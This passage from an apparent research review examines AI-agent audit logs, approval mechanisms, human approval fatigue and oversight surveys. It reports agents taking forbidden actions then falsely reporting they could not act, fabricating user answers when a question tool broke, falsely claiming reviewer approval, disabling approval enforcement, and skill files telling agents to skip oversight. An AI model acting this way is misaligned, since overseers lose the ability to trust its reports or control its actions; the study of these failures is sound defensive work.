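Knowles also found gaps in the log for Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, and these involved more sensitive events. The log omitted changes to an agent's authentication, conversation logging, sharing and publication. Someone able to edit an agent could have opened it to anonymous users and switched off the record of their conversations without the security team seeing either change. Microsoft also rated this fault "important" and fixed it by October 2025. In Knowles's tests, two of the four event types were missing again by mid-November. Microsoft replied in March 2026 that its engineers could not reproduce the problem.

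People found these cases by performing a known action and looking for it in the log, so the cases don't show how common such gaps are. *AgentLogs* (2026) is a dataset of cloud coding agent sessions on GitHub from May 2025 to September 2026, with more than 28 million tool calls. The model is unrecorded for 25.3% of sessions. The session record also often lacks the text that triggered the work, which may appear elsewhere in the log but can be hard to extract.

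Some vendors disclose that their records omit agent activity. In March 2026, Anthropic told customers in *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* that activity in Cowork, its agent for office tasks, did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, an interface for retrieving records. It advised them not to use Cowork for regulated work if they needed audit trails. In *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, Anthropic has since announced a beta that returns prompts, responses and tool calls from both products. It excludes Claude Code on the web and sessions run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

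Customers can also get approval decisions through a separate stream of events. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* warns that this stream does not replace audit logging. For sessions on employees' own computers, the Compliance API goes back at most 30 days, so a reviewer who arrives in the fifth month needs copies exported earlier.

As of July 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* stated that Atlas, the company's browser with a built-in agent, sent no logs to OpenAI's own Compliance API or to customers' security-monitoring systems. It told customers to keep regulated, confidential and production data out of Atlas, but the browser was on by default for customers on the Business plan.

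A gap in the logs does less damage to a review when it is published than when it is hidden. A reviewer who knows that Atlas sends no logs can report that a claim about its actions can't be settled, or look for evidence in the systems it used. Before the fix to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the same reviewer might have found no mention of a confidential file in the logs and concluded that nobody had used Copilot to read it.

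## Tests of whether a recorded approval controls what the agent does

A log can accurately record that someone clicked "reject" even though the software then carried out the action. To find such a fault, a tester has to give the agent a decision and check what changed in the systems it works on. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports tests of this kind covering AI models, agent frameworks and published workflows.

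### Two obligations and a paired test

In this account, a decision creates two obligations. Rejected work must not run, even if the software reverses it later. Approved work must finish within a set number of steps, as long as it is still possible and the conditions of the approval still hold. If a customer approves the cancellation of order A and rejects the cancellation of order B, the agent has to cancel A and leave B alone. The work outstanding at any moment is everything the latest decision authorises, minus what the agent has completed.

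A test that only checks whether an agent avoids rejected actions would reward a program that refuses everything. Deng and colleagues included such a program as a baseline. It executed none of 100 rejected actions but also completed none of 100 approved ones. A program that executes everything completed all the approved and rejected actions.

Each test runs twice with the same business data and proposed action, once with Approve and once with Reject. Afterwards, a program checks the actual orders and payments, not the agent's report of them. If the action happens in both runs, the decision had no effect on it. If it happens in neither, the approval didn't work.

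| What they tested | Approved work that finished | Work that ran without a valid approval |
|---|---|---|
| Three AI models | 293 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| CrewAI, after a paused run resumed | 336 of 672 | 0 of 672 |
| Google ADK, two approvals in one reply | One of the two, in all nine runs | None reported |
| Agno, after a condition changed or an approval was void | Varied by model | All eight cases with each model |
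| Published n8n workflows | 59 of 59, by selection | 4 of 59 |

### Models and frameworks

The models acted as customer-service agents for a simulated retailer. GPT-6.1-Sol completed 96 of its 100 approved tasks, Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 97 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed all 100. None executed a rejected action, which for each model is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%. Not all seven unfinished tasks were mistakes. In one, GPT-6.1-Sol found a price difference that the customer had not seen and reasonably asked for confirmation. In another, it cancelled the first of two orders but then asked again about the second, which the customer had already approved. A larger run left 68 of 3,300 approved tasks unfinished.

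The frameworks, which supply the harness around a model, did worse. CrewAI recorded approvals correctly, but when a run had paused at certain points where parallel branches meet or the path divides, it did not requeue the approved step, and half of the approved actions never happened. After a repair to the scheduling code, all 672 approved actions were completed. These runs reused 42 source tasks many times, so the 50% is not a failure rate to expect in practice.

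In Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), an agent proposed two cancellations and the user approved both. Both went ahead when the approvals arrived separately, but only one did when they arrived in a single reply.

An approval with no matching action is harmful if the approved action was a safeguard. A manager who has approved the cancellation of a mistaken payment will assume that the payment has stopped, even if the agent never cancelled it. Approvals with no matching action usually look harmless to a reviewer, like the unused grants in Zhao's email example.

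In two sets of tests, Agno made bank transfers that were no longer authorised. In the first, a person approved a transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then used up part of the money, and Agno made the transfer anyway. In the second, the person withdrew approval for one transfer and approved a different one, but Agno acted on the stored confirmation before it processed the new message. Each set had four such cases, and the originally approved transfer went through in all of them with all three models, although the set-ups differed slightly between models. A log of these runs would contain a genuine approval for every transfer, so a reviewer would have to check whether that approval was still valid when the money moved.

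### Workflows that act after "Reject"

n8n is a tool for building automated workflows out of connected steps, and users publish thousands of their designs for others to copy. Deng and colleagues selected 100 whose approval steps they could interpret, and 59 of them allowed a fair comparison between Approve and Reject. In 55, Reject stopped the action. The other four acted anyway.

Three of these never checked which button the person had pressed. One sent a reply to a customer, one queued a video for production and one published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection path correctly but then recorded the status as "Approved", so its record was also false, and a reviewer searching for approved items would have found a rejected one.

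All four workflows passed a check that an approval step existed. They would also pass an auditor who reads the design and sees an approval step before every sensitive action, or one who confirms from the log that the step ran each time. The faults only appear when someone presses Reject and checks the result. The online shop could propose deleting the dummy table it uses to test its logs, reject the proposal, and check whether the table is still there.

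Four in 59 is 6.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7% to 16.2%. The sample was not random, and the tests intercepted calls to outside services, so this rate is not an estimate of how many companies run workflows with this fault.

### What an approval has to specify

The shop's engineer approved "a database clean-up", and the agent deleted "orders_2024" in production. Software can detect this mismatch only if the approval contains something to compare with the pending action.

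| The approval specifies | Without it, at the shop |
|---|---|
| Exact arguments and target | "A database clean-up" covers any table on any server |
| Agent and task | Another agent that uses "db_admin" can rely on the same approval |
| Time limit and number of uses | An approval from March still covers a deletion in June |
| Policy version | A looser rule adopted later seems to justify the deletion |
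| Tool version | An update changes what "run_sql" does after the owner has agreed |
| Effects | The deletion also removes linked records that the owner never heard about |

Payment law has a precedent for the first row. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, point out that European rules link the code that authorises an online payment to the amount and payee shown on the customer's screen. If either changes, the code is invalid. Permissions for agents are often much broader. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that OAuth, the usual protocol for giving software access to an online account, lets a user permit "transfer" but not "transfer $100 to Bob". Permission for one step does not extend to the next. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a document but not to send it.

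Kodathala and colleagues examined ten agent runtimes and could measure the link between approval and action in eight approval mechanisms. Three, including the one in OpenAI's Agents SDK, executed only what the person had approved. One did so in part, and the other four could run an action that differed from the approved one. In five mechanisms, nothing in the approval itself limited it to a single use. By their reading, none of the runtimes produced an approval record that an outsider could verify.

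*Agenra* (2026) describes a stricter language for writing agents' permissions. Each permit matches one operation with its exact arguments, and the paper proves that a permit can release at most one call. A failed call also uses up its permit, so the agent has to ask again.

An expiry time only partly solves the problem of old approvals. *Approved Too Late* (2026) compared five simulated systems that adjust their own settings. After the same delay, a fresh check would have changed the verdict in 5.3% of cases in the most stable system and 48.4% in the least stable. Software should therefore recheck the conditions just before it acts, which Agno did not do with the reserve.

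*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that an approval should be a structured record that software checks immediately before the action, because a log entry that reads "Alice approved" omits most of the details needed for that check. Only one component holds the credential for the action, and it acts only if the approval matches the exact item, the policy version and the steps that led there. If the agent also holds the credential, it can bypass the check. The paper tests the design on artificial plans and records of past work, so its effectiveness in a live system is still unproven.

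Because tools also change, an organisation can limit an approval to one exact version of a tool, but the approved call then fails if someone withdraws that version before the call runs. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) proposes letting the approval cover a closed set of versions with the same permitted effects, so that the call can use a replacement already in the set.

A complete record of an action is weak evidence that a person approved it if the person saw something else. Kodathala and colleagues asked 15 language models to approve or refuse 23 requests that departed from the user's task, such as an email with an extra recipient. When the models saw only the agent's description, they refused 30% of the requests. When they saw a summary that separate software generated from the call itself, they refused 98%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test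 emails contained placeholder text that looked suspicious. The approvers in this test were models, and people may respond differently.

### Effects beyond the approved call

An approval can name the right command and still leave out much of what happens. In *Agent Approval Laundering*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe installing the software packages for Vite, a web-development tool. The approval record named the install command exactly, but the installation also ran a script that the project had set up and wrote files that the record did not mention. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, because package installers normally work this way.

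Zhang and colleagues compared 111 approval records with evidence of what ran, using six broad classes of effect, such as changes to files and use of the network. Forty records were missing at least one class. A reader could have filled the gaps in 23 of these from general knowledge of what each command does, and in another four from the project's configuration files, but the other 13 would have remained incomplete.

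They then tried to predict the effects of 17 workflows that the prediction software had not seen before, fixing the predictions before anything ran. Adding these predictions to the approval records cut the missing effects from ten to three. The effect classes are coarse, though. "Network" does not show where the data went, and "file" would not distinguish a temporary file from a customer database.

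They also prove a counterpart to Zhao's lemma for decisions made before the action. If two executions look identical in the approval record but call for different decisions, the human or program approving them needs more information or has to treat both as the riskier case.

Some effects are hard to predict, so software can also compare the outcome with the approval after the action runs. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes EffectMatch, a system that makes this comparison before committing a change and letting later steps proceed. On twelve business tasks, it allowed every correct execution and rejected the mismatch in all 39 combinations of task and planted fault. At the shop, EffectMatch would need an approval that listed the tables to delete, because "a database clean-up" would give it nothing to compare with the outcome.

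### Approvals that agents report or submit

All of this assumes that a person gave the approval. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) found in *The Agent Knew* that agents sometimes misreport their own authorisation. They gave four open-weight models simulated tasks in which a single fact, such as a line in a policy, determined whether an action was allowed. After reading that fact, the models took the forbidden action in 2% to 13% of runs, depending on the model.

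In some of these runs, the agent acted first and then asked for permission as if the action were still pending. When refused, it reported that it had been unable to act. Across 1,081 violations, the final report was false in 70% of the runs with such a late request and 8% of the others. Part of that gap comes from differences between models, since one model, Muse, gave false reports about 70% of the time whether or not it had asked late. After adjustment for model and task, the odds of a false report were still seven times as high when the agent had asked late.

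A reviewer who starts from the list of requests would see a refusal and an agent that seems to have obeyed it. The reviewer would find the unapproved action by starting instead from an independent log of what the agent did.

Real coding sessions contain similar cases. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 sessions, which an AI judge scored against written criteria. In one session, the tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned sixteen empty replies. The agent recorded a specific choice for each and saved the choices in a file that other agents were meant to treat as settled. The user discovered this only because they could not remember being asked anything. In other sessions, agents falsely claimed that review agents had approved their work. The judge found severe cases of agents weakening oversight in 1.9% of the sessions from a public dataset.

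An approval can also pass the platform's checks without explaining the decision. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines code changes at a London start-up where Manji is technical lead. From 3 October 2026, every change to the main version of the product needed approval from an account other than its author's. All 263 changes in the next two weeks had such an approval, but for 71 of them, the only valid one came from an AI agent using Manji's account.

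Manji had made some of these decisions personally and left others to the agents, without recording which. The 71 changes are therefore undecidable in Zhao's sense rather than proven failures. Manji proposes giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals that people give through a channel no agent can use. Agents should also lack the rights to change the approval rule. Earlier that autumn, during a recorded emergency, agents at the company had turned enforcement off for individual changes and then turned it back on.

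The start-up's records also show that an approval can lose its conditions when software reduces it to yes or no. An engineer approved two changes on condition that a colleague first fix a misleading figure. The platform stored two ordinary approvals, and both changes went in without the fix. If the software can't check a condition, the approver should withhold approval until someone has met it.

### More prompts or broader permissions

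Tying approvals strictly to actions takes time. At Manji's company, the platform cancelled an approval whenever the code changed afterwards, which happened 106 times and affected 84 of 332 changes, about a quarter. Reviewers approved 83 of those 84 again before they were merged. In 29 of the 106 cases, the only new material was an update from the main version of the code. One engineer described re-approving unchanged work as "close to zero effort", which suggests that many of these second approvals added little scrutiny.

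Predicting an action's effects also produces prompts. The policy Zhang and colleagues tried required a further decision in 17 of 18 cases. In 9 of the 17 workflows that ran, the action had no effects beyond those in the basic record. Repeated prompts can wear down attention, so a rule that looks strict may lead to less careful decisions.

Systems can reduce the number of prompts by reusing an old approval when the same request comes up again. Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed about 33,000 past reviews of agents' code under a strict rule that required the code, the policy and the test results to match. Reuse would have avoided only 0.9% of the reviews. Looser rules avoid more reviews but make more mistakes. When the researchers let short, apparently low-risk translations skip review, the outcome differed from the reviewer's recorded decision in about 63% of the additional cases.

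Some products offer a single permission for a whole session. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists the session-wide permissions in GitHub's Copilot CLI and the "always allow" option in Claude Code. These permissions reduce interruptions, but a reviewer cannot tell from them whether the person meant to allow a particular deletion.

Batch grants are a compromise between exact approvals and approving a whole script. Suppose the shop wants to remove 40 old tables. With exact approvals, the owner answers 40 prompts. If the owner approves one fixed script, a late change to one line invalidates the approval for all 40. A batch grant lists the 40 tables separately, along with the server, the agent and an expiry time. The owner approves the list once, software checks each deletion against it, and a mismatch stops only that deletion.

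Kodathala and colleagues describe a grant for cases when the full list is not known in advance. It fixes every argument except those it explicitly leaves open, which have limits such as a maximum amount or text length. Recipients, accounts and file locations are always fixed. The grant covers one tool in one session, for a set number of uses. By default, five consequential actions or $200 within ten minutes triggers a new prompt that no grant can satisfy.

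The researchers tested such grants on simulated approvers, using a request in which the recipient had been changed. One approver read the main fields but sometimes overlooked a change. With grants available, its error rate fell from 20% to zero. Another approved 30% of prompts without reading them, and its error rate rose from 30% to 70%, because a carelessly approved grant also covers later uses. The researchers chose the approvers' habits, so the percentages are weak evidence about real people. But they suggest that a grant deserves more attention than a single approval, perhaps from a second person.

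A grant also lets the approver judge the combined result. An owner who sees all 40 tables in one list may notice that together they hold the only copy of last year's orders, which is hard to spot when approving the tables one prompt at a time. For cases like Huang's 47 approved operations, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes that each prompt show what the pending action would complete when combined with the earlier ones.

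Sharma and colleagues would avoid the extra prompts by deriving permission from the task. An instruction to free space on the test database would authorise only the operations the task requires. This would have blocked the deletion in production, but a task that involved production data would still need the data owner's permission.

A batch grant seems better for routine work with a known list of targets, because the software compares each target with the list, a check that people are likely to skip. Individual approval makes more sense for irreversible actions whose targets become known only during the task. The shop's clean-up was routine, and a grant listing the unused tables on the test server would have stopped the deletion of "orders_2024" no matter how quickly the engineer clicked, as long as only the component checking the grant could send commands to the database.

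## Studies of people, usage data and surveys on why approvals and logs get little scrutiny

A batch grant protects the shop only if the data's owner reads the list, and someone has to open the log to discover an unapproved deletion. The engineer approved "a database clean-up" without checking which server the agent would use. In a separate failure, nobody compared the database server's log with the list of grants for the next three months. Experiments and usage data cover careless approval fairly well, but most of the evidence on unread logs comes from surveys that security companies paid for.

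### Why people approve without looking

Habituation means responding less to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. An engineer who has already approved forty harmless commands in a day will probably look less closely at the next one. Automation bias, the over-reliance on machines identified as a risk in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, can affect even the first prompt of the day.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on both. It adds a slower effect that Bainbridge named the "irony of automation" in 1983: the more work a system takes over, the less practised its operator is when something goes wrong. It is a position paper that applies these ideas to AI agents without testing them.

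Approving prompts with little scrutiny is usually called approval fatigue, which implies that habituation is the cause. Showing fewer prompts should help if that is true, but it will change little if people defer to the agent from the start or if the prompts leave out facts they need.

### Experiments with people supervising agents

The largest experiment comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about the company's coding agent. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

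The decline fits habituation, but even early in a session about five in six testers approved the command. They may have brought the habit from other work. They also had little to lose, because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace manual approval with an automated check.

The test was more realistic because the testers weren't told what to look for. By contrast, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a user study of about 200 US adults in which every permission question came with a warning that the agent might collect incorrect or unnecessary data. The study is therefore better evidence of people's preferences than of their everyday alertness.

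People outside the software industry did better on an easier task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 US residents supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the excessive ones and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

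Some of these approvals were probably deliberate. Thirty of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 12 let it read recent bank transactions and 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. People can welcome an action that goes beyond the task, so the 40.3% figure doesn't measure inattention alone.

The content of the approval prompt also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports a study in which 80 unpaid volunteers each saw one of four kinds of prompt and judged 12 requests, six of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only", and the agent asks to send a file it built from raw invoice rows. The recipient and the tool are acceptable, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by learning where the file came from.

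| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

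Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last change, which only rearranged that information, had an uncertain effect. Forbidden approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower after adjustment, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 requests with each of the two fuller prompts, so neither had an advantage.

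Kodathala and colleagues had found that better summaries had a larger effect, but their approvers were language models. The extra information also takes people more time. At 100 prompts a day, the short description would take about 27 minutes and the full log about 64. The study stopped at 12 decisions, so it cannot show whether people would still read the log at the hundredth.

Developers report more careful review than the test with the planted command showed. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate.

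About 77% of the respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra rights, and 56.1% said they would never grant an agent full administrator rights. The interviews suggest why other requests get less attention. One participant complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and another had approved an action and then watched the agent do something other than what they expected.

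### What approval rates show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, while the company's August 2026 announcement gives 97%. Anthropic may not have counted approvals the same way in both posts, so the difference is weak evidence of a trend. Users were much stricter with plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presented for approval.

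These rates exclude actions that never produced a permission prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program, which can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

Automatic approval also becomes more common as accounts get older, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anthropic interprets this as trust building gradually, but adds that Claude Code asks about each action by default, so some users may just be adjusting it to suit their preferences. Cautious users may also stop using Claude Code sooner, which would also make automatic approval more common among older accounts.

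*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weak user review contributed to the damage in 105. Automatic approval was on in 80 of those 105, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files, as when a user approves "python3 setup.py" without seeing the script. Some reports fall into both groups. People rarely report sessions that went well, so the counts can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval causes harm.

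A high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten are bad. A perfect reviewer approves 99%, and one who approves everything without reading it approves 100%. A third who refuses 30 harmless requests but approves all ten bad ones has a rate of 97%, and so looks the strictest. Interpreting the rate requires knowing how many requests should have been refused.

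Planted requests supply that knowledge, so the 13.6% detection rate is much stronger evidence of poor review than the 97% approval rate. Very short decision times are also evidence, because nobody can check a long script in one second, but a slow answer may only mean that the engineer was doing something else.

Reversals are a third kind of evidence. If users often undo what they approved an hour earlier, they probably approved it carelessly. Anthropic has related data from Claude Code sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and a model then graded. Among the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those under the automated check. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Neither percentage applies to ordinary use, because the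 sample contains only flagged sessions.

### Instruction files that tell agents not to ask

Sometimes an agent has instructions not to ask the user before acting. A skill is a file of reusable instructions that an agent loads when a task matches the skill's description, and people copy skills from one another in large numbers. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) searched 1.53 million English-language skills from public GitHub repositories for lines that reduce human control, such as an instruction to proceed without asking the user or to skip the checks that run before a code change.

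About 88,000 skills, or 5.8%, contained at least one line that loosened control. Roughly three times as many (16.9%) contained a line that increased it, for instance by requiring explicit approval before deployment. In a hand-labelled sample, 70.1% of the loosening instructions applied unconditionally, not just in special settings such as automated tests. Software did most of the labelling and missed more loosening lines than it wrongly flagged, so 5.8% is probably too low.

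Instructions that loosen oversight are more common in skills that could do more damage. Among skills with similar amounts of text about oversight, those that run shell commands, install packages or use administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing such an instruction. They did not have more safeguards to compensate.

Sanko and Tian studied the files and did not test whether agents obey them. If the harness enforces an approval prompt, a skill's text cannot remove it, but can tell the agent to use an option that suppresses another program's prompts. If the only safeguard is another written instruction to ask first, the skill may override it. The shop should therefore record which skills the agent had loaded, along with the versions of the model, harness and tool. Otherwise a reviewer might find a deletion that ran without a prompt and have no way to learn why.

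Security scanners are a poor defence because they look for malicious content, and most of these lines were written only to avoid interruptions. The better of the two scanners that Sanko and Tian tested caught 46% of the loosening lines, and only 27% of its warnings were correct. When they gave the same language model their own definitions, it caught 61%, and 71% of its warnings were correct. Correcting the originals might be more effective, since half of all copies belong to 2.4% of the families of near-identical skills with loosening lines.

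### Surveys on who can read the log, and who does

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 67.0% of practitioners said they check an agent's reasoning, logs or sequence of steps, but mostly for work they delegated themselves. The evidence on what organisations do comes mainly from commercial surveys.

The security company Illumio surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. At least 35% therefore claimed general visibility but not the ability to audit every action. Companies that have this ability may never use it.

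In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals and found a similar contrast (*82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments*, 2026). While 68% had high confidence in their visibility into agents, 82% had discovered agents they did not know about in the past year. 38% said that when an agent exceeds its scope, the action needs human approval, 24% said someone must log it, and 11% said their systems block it.

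*Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance's report on the same survey, comes closest to measuring whether anyone checks agents' activity. It found that monitoring was largely periodic at 59% of organisations, but "periodic" could mean anything from daily to yearly.

The other surveys cover the related topics of accountability (reported in Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents*, 2026), incidents involving trusted users (Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*, 2026), and identity (Cloud Security Alliance's *Organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent from human actions*).

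| Sponsor | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Illumio | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | 49% can see and audit every agent action |
| Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | 82% found previously unknown agents |
| Aembit | 228 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | More than two thirds cannot clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's |
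| Gravitee | 900 senior technology leaders in the US and UK, October 2026 | One in eight can fully reconstruct what an agent did 30 days ago |
| Trellix | 600 chief information security officers | About seven hours to detect an incident involving insiders, who may be people or agents |

All five sponsors sell security or management products, and a finding that companies lack control helps sell them. Token Security and Aembit also helped write the questionnaires for the surveys they paid for. Respondents judged their own organisations, and nobody checked their answers against logs. An executive may not know whether the audit log is on or whether an engineer regularly reads it.

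Small changes in wording can also produce misleading trends. Help Net Security's *AI agents have access to key data across the enterprise* (2025) reports a SailPoint survey in which 52% of companies could track and audit all the data that agents used or shared. Illumio's later figure of 49% concerns actions and comes from different respondents, so it does not show a decline. Netskope (2026) reports that 91% of organisations discover what an agent did only after it has acted, but that would be true of any company that relies on reviewing logs, however soon it reviews them.

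These surveys are more useful for finding contradictions than for measuring how common a problem is. The same respondents who were confident in their visibility also reported finding unknown agents, an inconsistency that needs explaining even if the sample was unrepresentative. None of the published figures measure the share of agent logs opened by anyone other than the agent's operator.

Unread warnings are an old problem in computer security. In late 2013, intruders stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the US retailer Target. Security software had raised alerts, but staff decided they did not need immediate follow-up, and the company learned of the theft when the US Department of Justice contacted it that December. BetaNews' *90 percent of organizations face attacks involving lateral movement* describes a more recent Illumio survey about intruders who move between systems, in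 which alert fatigue was still among the main obstacles to detection.

A survey for the security company Cequence, reported in Global Security Mag's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, found that in about 4% of organisations the first sign of trouble with AI agents came from a customer or partner. That figure cannot include trouble that nobody has noticed yet.

### Organisational explanations

Logs may go unchecked because nobody has the job of reading them. In Gravitee's survey, fewer than one in ten organisations had a named person formally accountable for what their agents do. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, which reports on the Aembit survey, describes ownership of agents' access as fragmented. These surveys give the explanation some support, but they asked about responsibility for agents, and a company could assign someone to read the log without naming an owner for each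 agent.

Logs may also go unchecked because audits check only whether they exist. This is plausible, but nobody has shown it for audits of AI agents. Shi and DiFranzo argue that observability can become a substitute for accountability, because it leaves users to find errors when it is too late to intervene. In Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprises are in time-to-trust phase as they build AI autonomy foundations* (2026), 84% of respondents doubted they could pass an audit of agents' behaviour or access controls, which suggests that they expect auditors to check more than whether a log exists. NIST's AU-6 control requires review as well as recording, so the problem is not universal.

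People may also neglect logs because they face no consequences for doing so. In Gravitee's survey, 58% of organisations had revoked an agent's access during a live incident. Afterwards, only 25% held a named person responsible, and 17% changed nothing. In Trellix's survey, by contrast, 92% of security chiefs said their accountability for insider incidents had grown, and 69% worried about their own liability. Both results could hold if the pressure falls on executives but doesn't reach the people who would read the logs. None of the surveys covered here included a question about penalties for leaving a log unread.

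Lack of context is the best-supported explanation, because an experiment backs it. Volunteers approved far fewer forbidden requests when they could see the user's restriction and the agent's earlier steps. They were judging live requests, but the reader of a log faces the same difficulty with older and less familiar material. If more than two thirds of organisations cannot clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's, many reviewers start without knowing whether a person or an agent acted. Huang adds that people state what they want for a whole task, while the software prompts them about single operations, so the records may not state the outcome the user intended.

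The law or company policy sometimes limits who may review activity logs. In the Trellix survey, 46% of respondents named privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring as a barrier to detecting insider incidents, making it the most commonly named barrier. Restricting routine review to the agent's own accounts would avoid much of this problem, as long as employees do not share those accounts.

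### Fewer prompts for higher stakes

Yan's study gives little support to the idea that habituation is the main problem, because people were no stricter when a model filtered out harmless requests first. In a second group of 44 participants, the model had already allowed eight harmless actions and left the other ten for the participants to decide. Seven of those ten went beyond the task, and participants approved 46.1% of the seven, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on every action.

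A third group of 35 first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, yet participants approved 66.8% of the excessive actions that reached them. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel that the risk was under control, but Yan's data don't show whether it did, and not all participants were randomly assigned to groups.

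A day with 18 actions is too short to tire anyone, so cutting the number of prompts may help more in long sessions. But the gain may be limited, because testers in Anthropic's test caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even before they had seen many prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes software that reuses an approval within set limits on the tool and its arguments, but its user study had only 16 participants, too few to measure how often people miss a rare dangerous request.

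Asking people to approve plans may be more promising than asking them to approve fewer commands. The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that people engage with them, although they may be rejecting poor designs rather than dangerous ones. An approved plan binds the agent only if software then checks each action against it, as it does with a batch grant.

### Planted test cases

A company can copy Anthropic's test by occasionally showing its own staff a request they should refuse. The harness must block the request even if they approve it, and the log must mark it as a test so that a later reviewer does not report it as a real violation. A small number of tests gives only a rough estimate. If an engineer catches 3 of 20 planted requests, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 3% to 38%.

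The same approach works for logs. The shop could have its agent delete the dummy table without a grant and measure how long anyone takes to report it. If nobody reports it for a month, the shop has learned more about its review process than it could from a survey. None of these studies tested whether planted cases also make people more careful afterwards.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend training reviewers to recognise fatigue, rotating them, and adding friction at important decisions. These are reasonable ideas from other kinds of automation, and a company could use planted cases to test whether they work on its own staff.

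### Automated first readers

The automated check behind Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default for many users in August 2026, blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%) in Anthropic's test. Its block rate did not fall in long sessions. The check blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved. Adding the testers' review would have caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed.

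The check does worse on subtler cases. In an earlier evaluation, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff but missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The shop's engineer made the same kind of mistake about what "a database clean-up" covered, so automated checks can repeat the human error of applying an approval to an action it doesn't cover.

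The design does remove one source of error. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. At the shop, it would have received a request about the test database and a command for the production server, with a fair chance of detecting the conflict.

When approval is automated, a log entry marked "allowed" may record a model's decision, so a reviewer should not count it as a person's confirmation. Automated tools that review finished logs also raise false alarms.

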